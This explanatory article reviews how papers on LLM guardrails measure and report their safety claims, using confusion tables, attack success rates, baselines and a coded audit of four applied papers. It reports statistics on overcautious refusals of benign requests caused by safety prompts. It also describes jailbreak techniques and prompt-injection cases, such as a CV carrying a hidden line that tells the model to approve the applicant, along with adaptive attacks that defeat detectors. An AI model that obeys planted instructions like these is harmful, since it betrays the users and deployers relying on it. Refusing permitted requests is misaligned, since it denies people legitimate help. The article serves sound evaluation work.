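# Unquantified safety claims in papers on LLM guardrails, and how reviewers should judge them

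## What guardrail papers claim and the measures that test a claim

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. LLMs run chat assistants and, increasingly, agents that read mail, execute code or place orders. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but this training sometimes fails, so many developers add a guardrail, which is a component outside the main model that inspects inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block or change them. Papers that present a new guardrail, often for a single application such as a medical assistant or a vehicle network, tend to conclude that it makes the system safe. These papers often omit the numbers readers need to check that conclusion.

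### Where guardrails sit and what they are for

In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of the field, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) distinguish guardrails from defences that retrain the model or rewrite its instructions. A guardrail leaves the model unchanged and acts on its inputs and outputs. An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before it reaches the user. When an agent calls tools (a search engine, a mailbox, a command line), a guardrail can also check the call that the model proposes or the content that the tool returns. Microsoft supports all four positions in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. For plain models, it also offers a choice between blocking flagged content and only annotating it, which lets the content through.

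What a guardrail can catch depends on where it runs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for people who build agents, says that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final reply. A harmful tool call in the middle of the chain therefore goes unchecked unless the developer attaches a check to the tool itself.

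A guardrail may be a list of forbidden patterns, a small trained classifier, or a second LLM instructed to judge what it reads. Guardrails are often compared with Llama Guard, a family of small LLMs that Meta trained to sort text into hazard categories. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that because Llama Guard is a content moderator, its verdict on an agent's command to delete every file depends on the surrounding text rather than on the deletion being irreversible.

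Middleware is software between the user and the model that may combine several guardrails with routing, logging and rewriting. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), for example, one LLM classifier screens both requests and replies, and it checks the replies against lists of permitted and prohibited behaviour. When a system like this refuses a request, the refusal may come from the input filter, the output filter or the model itself.

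Guardrails mostly aim to stop two kinds of attack. One is the jailbreak, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as an attack by the system's own user, who words a request to get around the restrictions on the model's output. The user might ask the model to play a character with no rules, encode the request in Base64, or start with harmless questions and work toward the restricted request.

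A prompt injection is text that overrides the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the text in something the model will read, and the user is often the victim. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has an LLM score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. This can work because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text with no boundary between them. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness and tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

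### The two-by-two table

Most guardrails return a yes or a no, sometimes by comparing a score with a threshold. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes one that can also ask the user, but that is still unusual. When a yes-or-no guardrail is tested on prompts with known labels, each decision falls into one of four cells.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) report counts in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. They used Jev, a model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no question a developer asks, to screen prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open LLM. Jev blocked any prompt it scored at 0.5 or higher for harmfulness. The test set had 720 prompts labeled harmful and 250 benign ones, many of which sound dangerous.

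| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 698 (true positives, TP) | 22 (false negatives, FN) | 720 |
| Benign | 24 (false positives, FP) | 226 (true negatives, TN) | 250 |

The basic measures are ratios of these cells:

- Detection rate, which many papers call recall or true-positive rate, is TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful prompts that the guardrail flags. Here it is 698/720, or 96.9%.
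- False-positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign prompts that it wrongly flags: 24/250, or 9.6%.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are correct: 698/722, or 96.7%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Here it is 1,396/1,442, or 0.97.

Detection rate and false-positive rate each use a single row of the table, so the mix of harmful and benign prompts does not affect them. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on how many prompts of each kind the testers chose. This test had almost three harmful prompts for every benign one. The share of traffic that consists of attacks, called the base rate, is small in most live services, so precision there would be lower.

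F1 has the same problem, and it also leaves out true negatives. A guardrail that blocked all 970 prompts would have a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 74%, which would still give it a respectable-looking F1 of 0.85.

Papers also compute F1 in different ways. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses the version above, with "unsafe" as the positive class. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) computes F1 for each class and weights the average by class size. Other papers take a plain average. The Jev table gives 0.97, 0.95 and 0.94 respectively. These differences are small, but they are as large as many of the improvements that papers announce. A paper that reports F1 in its abstract therefore needs to define it somewhere. It also needs to state the threshold, because moving the cut-off from 0.5 changes every cell.

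### Attack success rate belongs to the whole system

All four measures describe the detector rather than what the user receives, because the model may still refuse a prompt that gets past an input filter. Wang and colleagues define a successful jailbreak as one in which the guardrail allows the exchange and a judge (a person, classifier or language model) labels the reply harmful. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the whole system does what the attacker wanted.

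The two quantities differ only slightly in the Jev test, where Qwen refused five of the 22 harmful prompts that passed the filter, leaving 17 answers out of 720. They differ more when the model refuses more. Wang and colleagues ran Llama Guard as an input filter for Llama-3-8B-Instruct against nine jailbreak methods. On average, the filter passed 70.4% of the attacks, but only 22.7% succeeded. Without the filter, 23.7% succeeded, so the filter lowered the success rate by only one percentage point.

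The two measures can rank guardrails in opposite orders. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked an LLM that controls a simulated household robot. They counted how often each guardrail failed to intervene and how often harm, such as a fire, then occurred in the simulator. RoboGuard, which checks the robot's plans against rules, let 82% of the attacks through, and harm followed in 24% of all attacks. A version of Llama Guard that read the instruction together with the camera image let only 54% through, but harm followed in 29% of all attacks.

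Papers sometimes use the same term for both levels, even within one definition. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports an attack measure that counts adversarial inputs that get past every guardrail. By that rule the Llama Guard figure above would be 70%, while Wang's rule gives 23%. Kuamr and colleagues describe "residual risk" as the chance that the model generates harmful content and the guardrail then accepts it, but their formula is the chance that the guardrail accepts content given that it is harmful. If a model produces harmful text in 5% of replies and the guardrail misses a fifth of those, the residual risk is 1% by the description and 20% by the formula. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) avoids this confusion by defining separate rates for harmful prompts that the input filter fails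 to block and those that get through the entire pipeline.

Even an accurate system-level rate is hard to interpret without knowing how successes were counted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that many published rates count attack goals, such as "get instructions for a phishing site", and credit the attacker if any of several tries succeeds. They examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 0.89 with 392 sampled replies per goal, while another scored 0.31 with one. A request that works only 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. The comparison therefore shows very little about which method is stronger.

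### Four claims that papers run together

The abstract of a guardrail paper may claim, in a couple of sentences, that the detector classifies well, makes the system safer, outperforms the alternatives and withstands attackers. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

A claim that a detector classifies well needs the counts of true and false positives and negatives, with the detection rate and false-positive rate at the same threshold. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) object to papers that report only AUC, a score for how well a detector ranks attacks above clean text over all possible thresholds. A deployed detector runs at one threshold, and they found detectors with high AUCs that still made many errors. The results also support the claim only for the kind of harm tested. In *What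 Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations while wrongly blocking 9% of acceptable cases. On prompt injections from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents with tools, it flagged 54% and wrongly blocked 10%. The false-positive rates were nearly the same, but the detection rates differed so much that reporting either one alone would mislead.

To show that the system is safer, authors need the undefended baseline: the same model and the same prompts with the guardrail removed. Cognetti and Krishnamachari, who say outright that good prompt classification does not establish how the complete system behaves, ran it. Qwen alone answered 527 of the 720 harmful-labelled prompts, and behind the filter it answered 17. Refusals of benign prompts went from 3 to 27 out of 250. Both changes belong in the claim. (An "answer" here means a reply with no recognisable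 refusal in it, which is weaker than a reply that someone has confirmed to be harmful.)

A paper that claims its guardrail beats the alternatives needs to test them all on the same prompts and the same model, with the same judge and counting rule. It also needs a way to handle trade-offs. The Jev paper compared a simple filter with a second design that blocked only the highest-scoring prompts outright. For prompts with middling scores, the second design let the model reply and then checked the reply. It answered 40 of the harmful prompts and refused 10 benign ones, while the simple filter answered 17 harmful prompts and refused 27 benign ones. Neither design is better overall without a decision about which error is worse, and the paper does not claim otherwise.

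Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of claim that a comparison can make. "Method A scored 65% and method B 40% in our test" is descriptive, and nobody need dispute it. "A would score higher in general" is inferential, and holds only if the test prompts fairly represent the intended population. "A is better" is evaluative, and requires both that the prompts be representative and that there be a reason to think the test measures what "better" ought to mean.

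The claim that a guardrail withstands attackers is the strongest of the four, since it covers attacks that nobody has written yet. Tests on a fixed list of old jailbreaks cannot support it, because a real attacker who is refused tries something else and, as Jia and colleagues observe, needs only one attempt to work. The relevant evidence comes from adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the specific guardrail under test. Jia and colleagues ran such attacks on two published detectors, PromptGuard and Attention Tracker, and found both detectors largely ineffective.

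Stacking guardrail layers protects less than it appears to when the layers miss the same attacks. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if their misses are independent, and NIST cautions that LLM-based detectors may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

### Three grades of unquantified claim

A safety claim is unquantified if the paper gives no numbers for it or gives numbers that don't measure the claimed safety. Such claims come in three grades, each illustrated here with an invented sentence.

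- No number at all: "Our middleware ensures that clinics can use the assistant safely." There is nothing here to check.
- A number without a comparison or a sample size: "Our middleware blocks 97% of attacks." That could be 29 attacks out of 30 or 2,910 out of 3,000, and the model might have refused most of them unaided.
- A number that measures something else: "With an F1 of 0.96, our middleware protects patients from harmful advice." The F1 may be perfectly correct, but it describes how a classifier sorted labelled prompts, and the sentence is about what patients get told.

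The mismatched number is the easiest to miss, because the authors may have measured it carefully and reported it in full.

### An invented paper

A hypothetical paper tests a hypothetical middleware layer placed between users and a general-purpose chat model. Its abstract states that the middleware "refuses 98% of harmful prompts". The test used 100 harmful prompts from one public set. The guardrail in the middleware blocked 60, and the model itself refused another 38. Without the middleware, the same model refused 84 of the same 100 prompts. The guardrail blocked none of the 50 benign prompts also sent through the middleware.

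## What applied guardrail papers report and what they leave out

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) audited all 72 LLM-centred papers published in 2023 and 2024 at eight leading security and software engineering conferences. Of these, 38 study the security or safety of LLMs themselves, and the rest use LLMs for tasks such as finding and repairing bugs. Only some of the 38 can be guardrail papers, so the audit describes their wider research field and provides little information about guardrails specifically. All 72 papers had also passed peer review at selective venues, which many applied guardrail papers have not.

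Fifteen researchers did the coding. Two of them independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls. They gave each pitfall one of six labels: does not apply, unclear from the text, not present, partly present (it affects some of the method), present (it affects the whole paper) or likely present. "Likely present" was for strong circumstantial cases, such as a test set that was already online when a developer gathered training data from the web. Wherever a pitfall was at least likely, the readers also noted whether the paper discussed it. The two readers then settled their differences, and passed 25 of the 648 decisions to a larger group. Their agreement averaged 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is decent for judgements of this kind, but individual labels are open to dispute.

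The counts below include pitfalls that were likely, partly or fully present.

| Pitfall | Papers affected, out of 72 | Papers whose authors discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Model not identified precisely enough to rerun the test | 62 | 0 |
| Test data may have leaked into training data | 47 | 10 |
| Findings from one model stretched to cover others | 34 | 5 |
| Inputs cut off because they exceed what the model can read | 24 | 10 |
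| One fixed or poor prompt for every model | 23 | 5 |
| Model may rely on features unrelated to the task | 22 | 2 |
| Training text from the web, with no check for poisoning | 20 | 0 |
| Labels from an LLM, with no check that they are right | 15 | 9 |
| Training on text that other LLMs wrote | at least 10 | 0 |

All 72 papers had at least one pitfall partly or fully present, largely because 62 of them did not fully specify which model they had tested. Authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls in their own papers. Some pitfalls are hard to avoid, so Evertz and colleagues recorded discussion separately and treated it as good practice.

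A paper that doesn't name the model version omits a detail that can greatly change its results. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published hate-speech detector whose paper had named the model only as GPT-4. The detector caught 82% of the hateful posts with one GPT-4 snapshot (a dated version of the model) and 41% with a later one. Any guardrail that uses a commercial LLM to classify text is exposed to the same problem. The undefended baseline also depends on the snapshot. In a test of 1,000 attack attempts per snapshot, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time against another. An author who measured the bare model on the weaker snapshot and the guarded model on the stronger one would see the attack success rate fall by more than two-thirds, even if the guardrail did nothing.

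More than half of the leakage cases (27 of 47) are labelled "likely", and when the team tested whether seven models had memorized one well-known dataset of vulnerable code, it found no memorization. A more serious limit for guardrails is that the nine pitfalls don't cover the omission of a false-positive rate, an undefended baseline or an adaptive attack. A guardrail paper could avoid all nine and still claim to block 97% of attacks without giving anything to compare that figure to. Readers also can't separate out the results for guardrail papers, because the team deliberately reported pitfalls only in aggregate.

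### Re-tests of prompt-injection defences

Jia and colleagues come closer to covering the omissions that matter for guardrails, although they offer a critique with re-tests rather than a count. They concede that most studies report how often attacks succeed or escape detection, but they criticize what those studies tested against.

StruQ and SecAlign retrain the model to ignore instructions hidden in data. Neither is a guardrail, because they change the model itself, but researchers evaluate them in much the same way. The original evaluations relied mainly on one injected instruction, "Print exactly Hacked!", and reported that even optimised attacks almost never worked. (In an optimised attack, a program searches for the string of characters most likely to make the model follow the injected instruction.) On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the model carried out the attacker's task, the reported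 scores were 0.04 for StruQ and 0 for SecAlign.

Jia and colleagues replaced the single instruction with a range of tasks, including spam detection, summarising and multiple-choice exam questions. On their two benchmarks, the optimised attack scored 0.80 and 0.88 against StruQ, and 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign. These figures are rough because they come from only 50 and 25 cases, but most of the gaps are far too big to be explained by the small samples. The defences held up better against handwritten attacks. On the first benchmark, a combination of common handwritten tricks scored 0.52 against the undefended model, 0.03 against StruQ and 0.06 against SecAlign, so a claim limited to handwritten attacks would largely have held up in the re-test.

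The original papers also said that the defences left the model as useful as before. Their evidence was that the defended and undefended models beat an older model, davinci003, about equally often, as judged by another LLM. But two models can beat a weak opponent equally often and still differ a lot in quality. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with the undefended original, the StruQ model won 22% of comparisons and the SecAlign model 36%, where equal quality would give about 50%. On one benchmark of tasks with known answers, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign.

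Another defence, Instruction Hierarchy, trains a model to give the developer's instructions priority over text from less trusted sources. The paper that introduced it did not specify which injected prompts it used. OpenAI deployed the method in GPT-4o mini, where the handwritten attack scored 0.68 and 0.75. The method may stop the attacks tested in the paper, but outside readers can't check this without a description of those attacks.

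The recurring faults in evaluations of detectors, which are guardrails in the strict sense, were relying on AUC alone and not testing adaptive attacks. AUC doesn't show the error rates at the threshold in use. Jia and colleagues name several defences that were evaluated without adaptive attacks, but they chose their cases to make an argument, so the list can't be used to estimate how common the fault is.

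### What the reviews add

Broader reviews find the same unevenness but don't count how often it occurs. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of LLM safety evaluation, singles out attack success rate as a widely used metric with no agreed method of measurement. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), which synthesised 373 studies of LLM evaluation and safety, found that organisations differ in the attackers they assume, the number of attempts they allow, the judges they use and how they report results.

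For each attack result, Ulurmak and Kurban tried to record the target model, the judge, what the attacker could access and the attempt budget. For each defence, they tried to record how robust it was and how much it reduced usefulness. When these details were missing, they kept only a narrower claim in words. When protocols differed in a way that changed what a number meant, they didn't compare the numbers. Omissions therefore also affect later reviewers, who can't use the result. They also cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

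Statements such as "most guardrail papers omit false positives" are impressions until someone counts the omissions, and the evidence above is not such a count. One search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no audit of this kind, which is weak evidence that none exists. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) gathers 198 references that propose attacks on LLM systems, defences for them, or both. Someone could take the defence papers from a list like that and check whether each reports a baseline, a false-positive rate and the other items.

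### Four applied papers, item by item

The four papers coded below, dated October 2025 to September 2026, give examples of these omissions. They are a convenience selection rather than the result of a systematic search, so they can't be used to estimate what percentage of papers in the field have the same omissions. All four cover general filters or attack detectors, and none is specific to health, education or finance.

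- Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, present a small LLM that labels Russian and English text as safe or unsafe.
- Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, combine three small neural networks to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections.
- Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*, have one LLM argue that a prompt is an injection and another argue that it is harmless, after which a third gives a verdict.
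- Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, present a different system with the same name and a similar idea. Its debaters argue about a model's reply and must cite a written policy.

The entries describe each paper's main text, without appendices.

| | Oblakov and colleagues | Neves and colleagues | Wu and Maslowski | Suleymanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | not found in the text | not found in the text | not found in the text | not found in the text |
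| Simple baseline | the same base model, without the extra training, given a guard prompt | four general LLMs prompted as detectors | one LLM asked for a verdict directly | one LLM with a single judging prompt |
| False-positive rate and sample size | 1.6% of 4,234 plain requests; 13.9% of 3,599 disguised ones | 53% on a 200-prompt set; number of benign prompts not found in the text | 0.9% to 26.4% of 330 benign prompts, depending on the LLM | 5.7% to 11.5%, given as specificity; number of benign items not found in the text |
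| Named attack set | 19 benchmark groups, 16 of them public | 50 in-house prompts; JBB-Behaviors (200 prompts) | LLMail-Inject (5,000 sampled attacks); Qualifire | eight sets of 50 to 450 items; a suite covering nine attack styles |
| Adaptive test | not run, as the authors state | not found in the text | not run, as the authors state | not found in the text |
| Ablation | successive versions compared, but not under controlled conditions | single networks against the combination | only the comparison with the single LLM | policy documents and rounds of debate varied |
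| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for the reserved test set; few elsewhere | not found in the text | not found in the text | not found in the text, apart from agreement between human labellers |
| Released materials | model weights; test sets and evaluation code withheld | not found in the text | code and prompts | code, data and model outputs |

All four papers test the guardrail as a classifier, on prompts or replies with known labels, without running it in front of a live model. Such tests can support claims about classification, but not about what happens to users. Suleymanov and colleagues make the second kind of claim when they describe their system as "effectively neutralizing high-risk attacks", but their evidence is a detection rate of 95.7% on replies that people had already labelled. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested the Jev filter by running the model both with and without it, which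 shows that an applied paper can include this baseline.

All four papers include a simple baseline, and Wu and Maslowski's changes how their results should be read. On NotInject, a set of harmless prompts full of words that set off injection detectors, their system passed 99% of prompts when it ran on the small model Phi-4-mini, which is better than the published scores of several well-known products. But the same model also passed 99% when asked directly, without the courtroom. On the Qualifire benchmark, the direct version had the higher F1 with all three LLMs tested. Wu and Maslowski state plainly in the abstract that the new system is generally the worse detector.

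Full reporting also lets readers catch mistakes. In one table, Wu and Maslowski report that their system caught 65% of Qualifire jailbreaks with the model Gemma. Another table gives recall on the same benchmark as 83%. The two figures should match, and the few prompts that failed to run can't explain the gap. Readers couldn't have noticed the discrepancy if the paper had included only one of the tables. The direct version does better on either figure, so the conclusion stands.

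In their abstract, Neves and colleagues report an F1 of 0.92 on 50 in-house prompts. For the 200 prompts of the public set JBB-Behaviors, which the system had not seen, they report an AUROC (the same measure as AUC) of 0.747. A reader can't compare the two results because F1 and AUROC are different measures. The abstract omits the F1 on the public set, which the body of the paper gives as 0.714. On that set, the system caught 85% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 53% of benign ones.

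The system's F1 of 0.714 is only about 0.05 higher than a filter that flagged every prompt would score. The three published rates are consistent with each other only if about half of the 200 prompts were harmful. With 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, flagging everything would give 100 true positives, 100 false positives and no misses, for an F1 of 200/300, or 0.667. One of the system's component networks also scored 0.667 on this set. The 0.714 is somewhat inflated, because it comes from the threshold that gave the best F1 on those same 200 prompts.

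The in-house figure is even less reliable. An LLM wrote the 50 prompts, and Neves and colleagues acknowledge that it may have reproduced attacks already in public circulation. To their credit, they call the test a feasibility probe and say it can't support claims of statistical significance. But the paper also lists two versions of the combined system with the same three networks, averaging and threshold, and reports an F1 of 0.87 for one and 0.92, the headline result, for the other. On 50 prompts, those scores are consistent with five errors and three errors, a difference of two prompts.

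Suleymanov and colleagues compare their system, CourtGuard, with seventeen others. Its best configuration has an average accuracy of 0.87, which they call state of the art, but five of the other systems have 0.86. The test sets have 50 to 450 items and the paper gives no uncertainty intervals, so without further evidence this difference should count as a tie. On a separate suite with human-checked labels, two other systems reach an accuracy of 0.919 and the best CourtGuard configuration reaches 0.918, though it leads on some other measures.

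The paper's ablation is useful, but its results are more mixed than the text suggests. The paper claims that grounding the debate in one policy document gives a significant leap over a static version that retrieves no policy. Accuracy rose on three of four test sets with one underlying model but fell on three of four with the other, Llama-3-70B. The gains became consistent only with a second policy document. A reviewer who read the claim and skipped the table would misjudge which part of the system produced the gains.

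A paper may also use the word "adaptive" for an attack that isn't adapted to the guardrail. Suleymanov and colleagues built one of their test sets with what they call a modified adaptive attack, but they tuned it to draw detailed harmful replies out of the answering model, not to get those replies past CourtGuard. A reviewer who sees the word and credits the paper with testing CourtGuard against an adaptive attack would be wrong.

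Of these papers, Oblakov and colleagues' reports the most, which is partly why it raises the most concerns. They report that their guardrail ranks third of 35 on a combined score over all 19 benchmark groups, and fifth without their own three test sets. They also report near-perfect detection of Russian prompt injections (4 misses in 4,417), and add that at least 27% of that test set overlaps their training data.

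Most usefully, they set one test set aside before development and ran the finished model on it once. On two earlier sets, the guardrail had wrongly flagged 4% and 19% of safe replies. On the reserved set, it wrongly flagged 40 of 71 safe replies (56%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 67%), a result that a product team would be tempted to leave out. All of these replies answered attempted attacks, and many stayed in character for a role-play, so the figure may not carry over to ordinary traffic.

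This paper lists the most weaknesses of the four because Oblakov and colleagues looked for them, so ranking the papers by listed weaknesses would get the order backwards. Where the other papers' figures are marked "not found in the text", readers can't tell whether the true figures are better or worse. However, Oblakov and colleagues withheld their test sets and evaluation code, so outsiders can run the released model on public data but can't reproduce most of the internal results.

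The table has no example of an attack tuned against the guardrail under test, but some applied papers do include such tests. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which has an LLM grade each query's harmfulness on a numerical scale, reports tests on both adaptive attacks and benign prompts. Its method section also specifies details that many papers leave vague. It states what the attacker can see (only the replies, or the model's internals too), caps the number of rounds, and counts an attack as successful only if a judge finds harm in what the whole system returns. If the guardrail blocks the query, the judge assesses the fixed safe message that the system returns. This makes clear what the attack success rate measures, although the definition assumes that the judge is reliable.

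### Why the numbers go missing

There is little evidence that page limits explain these omissions. Zhang and colleagues cite lack of space, but as the reason for moving part of their literature review to an appendix. A false-positive rate with its sample size takes half a line, and so does a model's version number, the most common omission in Evertz and colleagues' audit. Lack of space can't explain leaving out details this short, though it may explain a missing ablation, which needs extra experiments and a table for the results.

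Evertz and colleagues think that authors often don't recognise the problem. None of the 62 papers with a poorly identified model discussed the matter, whereas 9 of the 15 that relied on unchecked LLM labels discussed that issue. Missing norms would produce the same pattern. If no standard sets how many attempts an attacker gets, as Ulurmak and Kurban suggest in their survey, an author can omit the number without breaking any rule that a reviewer could cite.

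Limits on data can explain why a paper uses generated test prompts or keeps its prompts private, but not why it omits the counts behind its results. Neves and colleagues say they generated their own test prompts because real labelled attacks are scarce, heavily imbalanced and often under licences that bar commercial use. When they retrained an earlier version of their model on permissively licensed data alone, its F1 dropped by about 0.16. Companies also have reasons to keep data private. Neves and colleagues, most of whom work for a technology company, list ownership of the dataset and the evaluation suite among their goals for the next version. Oblakov and colleagues withheld their data but still reported the number of benign prompts behind nearly every false-positive rate.

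Some guardrail papers are closer to product descriptions than to experiments, and research on another kind of tool offers a possible parallel. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026) covers tools that automate systematic reviews. Among papers on tools for screening studies, 39.3% of those that describe software or products report no evaluation, against 3.8% of those that study LLM methods. Nobody has shown that guardrail papers split the same way, but it would be unsurprising, since a paper written to explain how a system works can seem complete without an evaluation.

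Missing error rates are easiest to excuse in guardrails for settings where nobody has agreed what an error is. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe a supervising program that checks each reply a model proposes before the user receives it. They have applied it to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming distressed pupils in schools. One of their example rules requires a reply to reach a minimum empathy score whenever the user seems frustrated. People judge such behaviour by social norms and over a long conversation, so there is no ready-made list of prompts labelled harmful and benign, and a false-positive rate is hard to define. Ramnauth and colleagues say that their framework gives no absolute guarantees. Developers of such systems can still count how often the supervisor rejected a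 reply, and how often a therapist or teacher who saw the exchange agreed with the decision.

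## Baselines and ablations: how much the guardrail itself adds

To show what a guardrail adds, a paper has to run the same prompts without it, and then with something cheaper in its place. A reviewer should look for five comparisons, roughly in order of cost:

1. the same model with no guardrail;
2. the same model with a short safety instruction;
3. a keyword filter or a small trained classifier;
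4. a general-purpose LLM asked whether the input is harmful;
5. an existing guardrail, at a threshold where it wrongly flags the same share of benign prompts as the new one.

Many papers skip simpler baselines and compare their guardrail with other guard models. *GLiGuard* (2026), for instance, compares a classifier of 0.3 billion parameters with six guard models of 7 to 27 billion. This helps readers who already want a guard model and would like a smaller one. Readers deciding whether to install one at all need comparisons with simpler baselines, such as the same system without a guard model.

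### The bare model and the written instruction

The first baseline is the model with no guardrail, because its own training may already make it refuse most malicious prompts. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia et al., 2025) tested a bare model, the open chat model Vicuna-13B, alongside 14 guardrails on 11,387 prompts, 1,844 of them malicious. It counted each refusal by Vicuna as a flag. The bare model's F1 was 0.68, higher than that of seven of the guardrails. Vicuna is an old model that refuses less than most current ones, so a current model would probably be a harder baseline to beat.

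A developer can also just write an instruction into the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's message. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a fixed safety prompt as one of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, using 100 harmful requests. When they added a ready-made attack string to each request, attacks succeeded 32% of the time without the safety prompt and 13% with it. When a program searched for wording that worked against the safety prompt, attacks succeeded 74% of the time without it and 75% with it.

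If a paper tests a guardrail only on ready-made attacks and reports that attack success fell from 32% to 13%, the guardrail may have done no better than a one-paragraph instruction. But the instruction also raised Vicuna's refusal rate on a matched set of benign requests from 8% to 39%.

More elaborate instructions show the same trade-off. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested SAGE, a published defence that adds instructions to the prompt. On one set of disguised harmful requests, SAGE cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini from 55% to 6%. In a separate test on benign requests, it raised the same model's refusal rate from 4% to 59%. Papers therefore need to report refusals of benign requests for every baseline as well as for the guardrail.

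### Cheap filters and general-purpose models

Keyword filters set a low bar for detection. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, wrote rules for typical injection phrases and found that the rules caught only 3.5% of injections in their main test set. The same rules flagged 23% of 1,472 harmless prompts, most of them about security or how models behave. The second figure is more useful to a reviewer, because a new guardrail that flags a similar share of such prompts may also be reacting to their vocabulary.

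Small trained classifiers are much harder to beat. Shire and Kim trained one that only counts words and pairs of words, and it reached an F1 of 0.966. DeBERTa, a neural language model they trained on the same 27,093 prompts, reached 0.988, so counting words is enough to get most of DeBERTa's score. The remaining gap still matters, because the word counter wrongly flagged 5.1% of ordinary benign prompts and DeBERTa 1.2%, a fourfold difference that isn't visible in the F1 scores. Both did badly on the harmless security prompts, where the word counter wrongly flagged 41% and DeBERTa 38%.

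Zizzo and colleagues tested a baseline that needs even less compute, a random forest, which classifies by taking a vote among many simple decision trees. Theirs looked only at which individual words appeared in a prompt. On new prompts from the datasets it had trained on, it caught 62% of attacks, almost all its flags were correct, and its F1 was 0.76. That beat several products, but the comparison favoured the forest because the products' makers hadn't trained them on those datasets.

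The fairer test used datasets that the forest had never seen. Its detection rate fell to 40% and its F1 to 0.57, and Zizzo and colleagues conclude that it doesn't generalise well. But most of the other defences struggled there too. The forest came sixth of the 15 entries, level with Granite Guardian (0.56), a guard model of eight billion parameters, and ahead of Llama Guard 2 (0.47). A small classifier built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, came first with 0.72. (The entry for Microsoft's Azure filter is identical in the two results tables. Its accuracy fits only the unseen datasets, so readers should ignore it in the other table.)

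Zizzo and colleagues offer two readings of their results. The public datasets may represent real jailbreaks, in which case classifiers that need far less compute are competitive with LLM-based guardrails. Or LLM-based guardrails may generalise better, and the public datasets are too narrow to show it. The results don't show which reading is right, but either is a problem for a paper that tests a compute-heavy guardrail on the same public data and leaves out the lightweight classifier.

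The opposite kind of baseline is a large general model with no special training for the job. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised products with six general models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. The test set had 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions, and a single score combined detection and false alarms. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.93, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of benign prompts. NVIDIA's NeMo, the best specialised product, scored 0.82 and wrongly flagged 18.9%.

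All six general models scored above all five products, although the gap between the weakest general model (0.825) and NeMo (0.820) is far too small to be meaningful. The comparison also calls for caution because the systems ran at very different false-positive rates. GPT-4 may have benefited from doing the first round of labelling, although two experts then reviewed the labels and GPT-4 was tested on a separate evaluation set. Two of the products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught almost no plainly worded harmful requests, but they recognised some known jailbreaks and may have been built only to spot attack patterns.

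The general models in that study are long out of date, so a reviewer should expect a stronger baseline now. This is a normal request. *ConsisGuard* (2026) compares its guardrail with seven general models and with other guardrails, and *UniGuard* (2026) includes GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among its baselines.

Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models answer some requests that they classify as harmful in a separate prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. An obvious baseline for any guardrail that consists of an LLM call is therefore to have the protected model classify each request before answering it.

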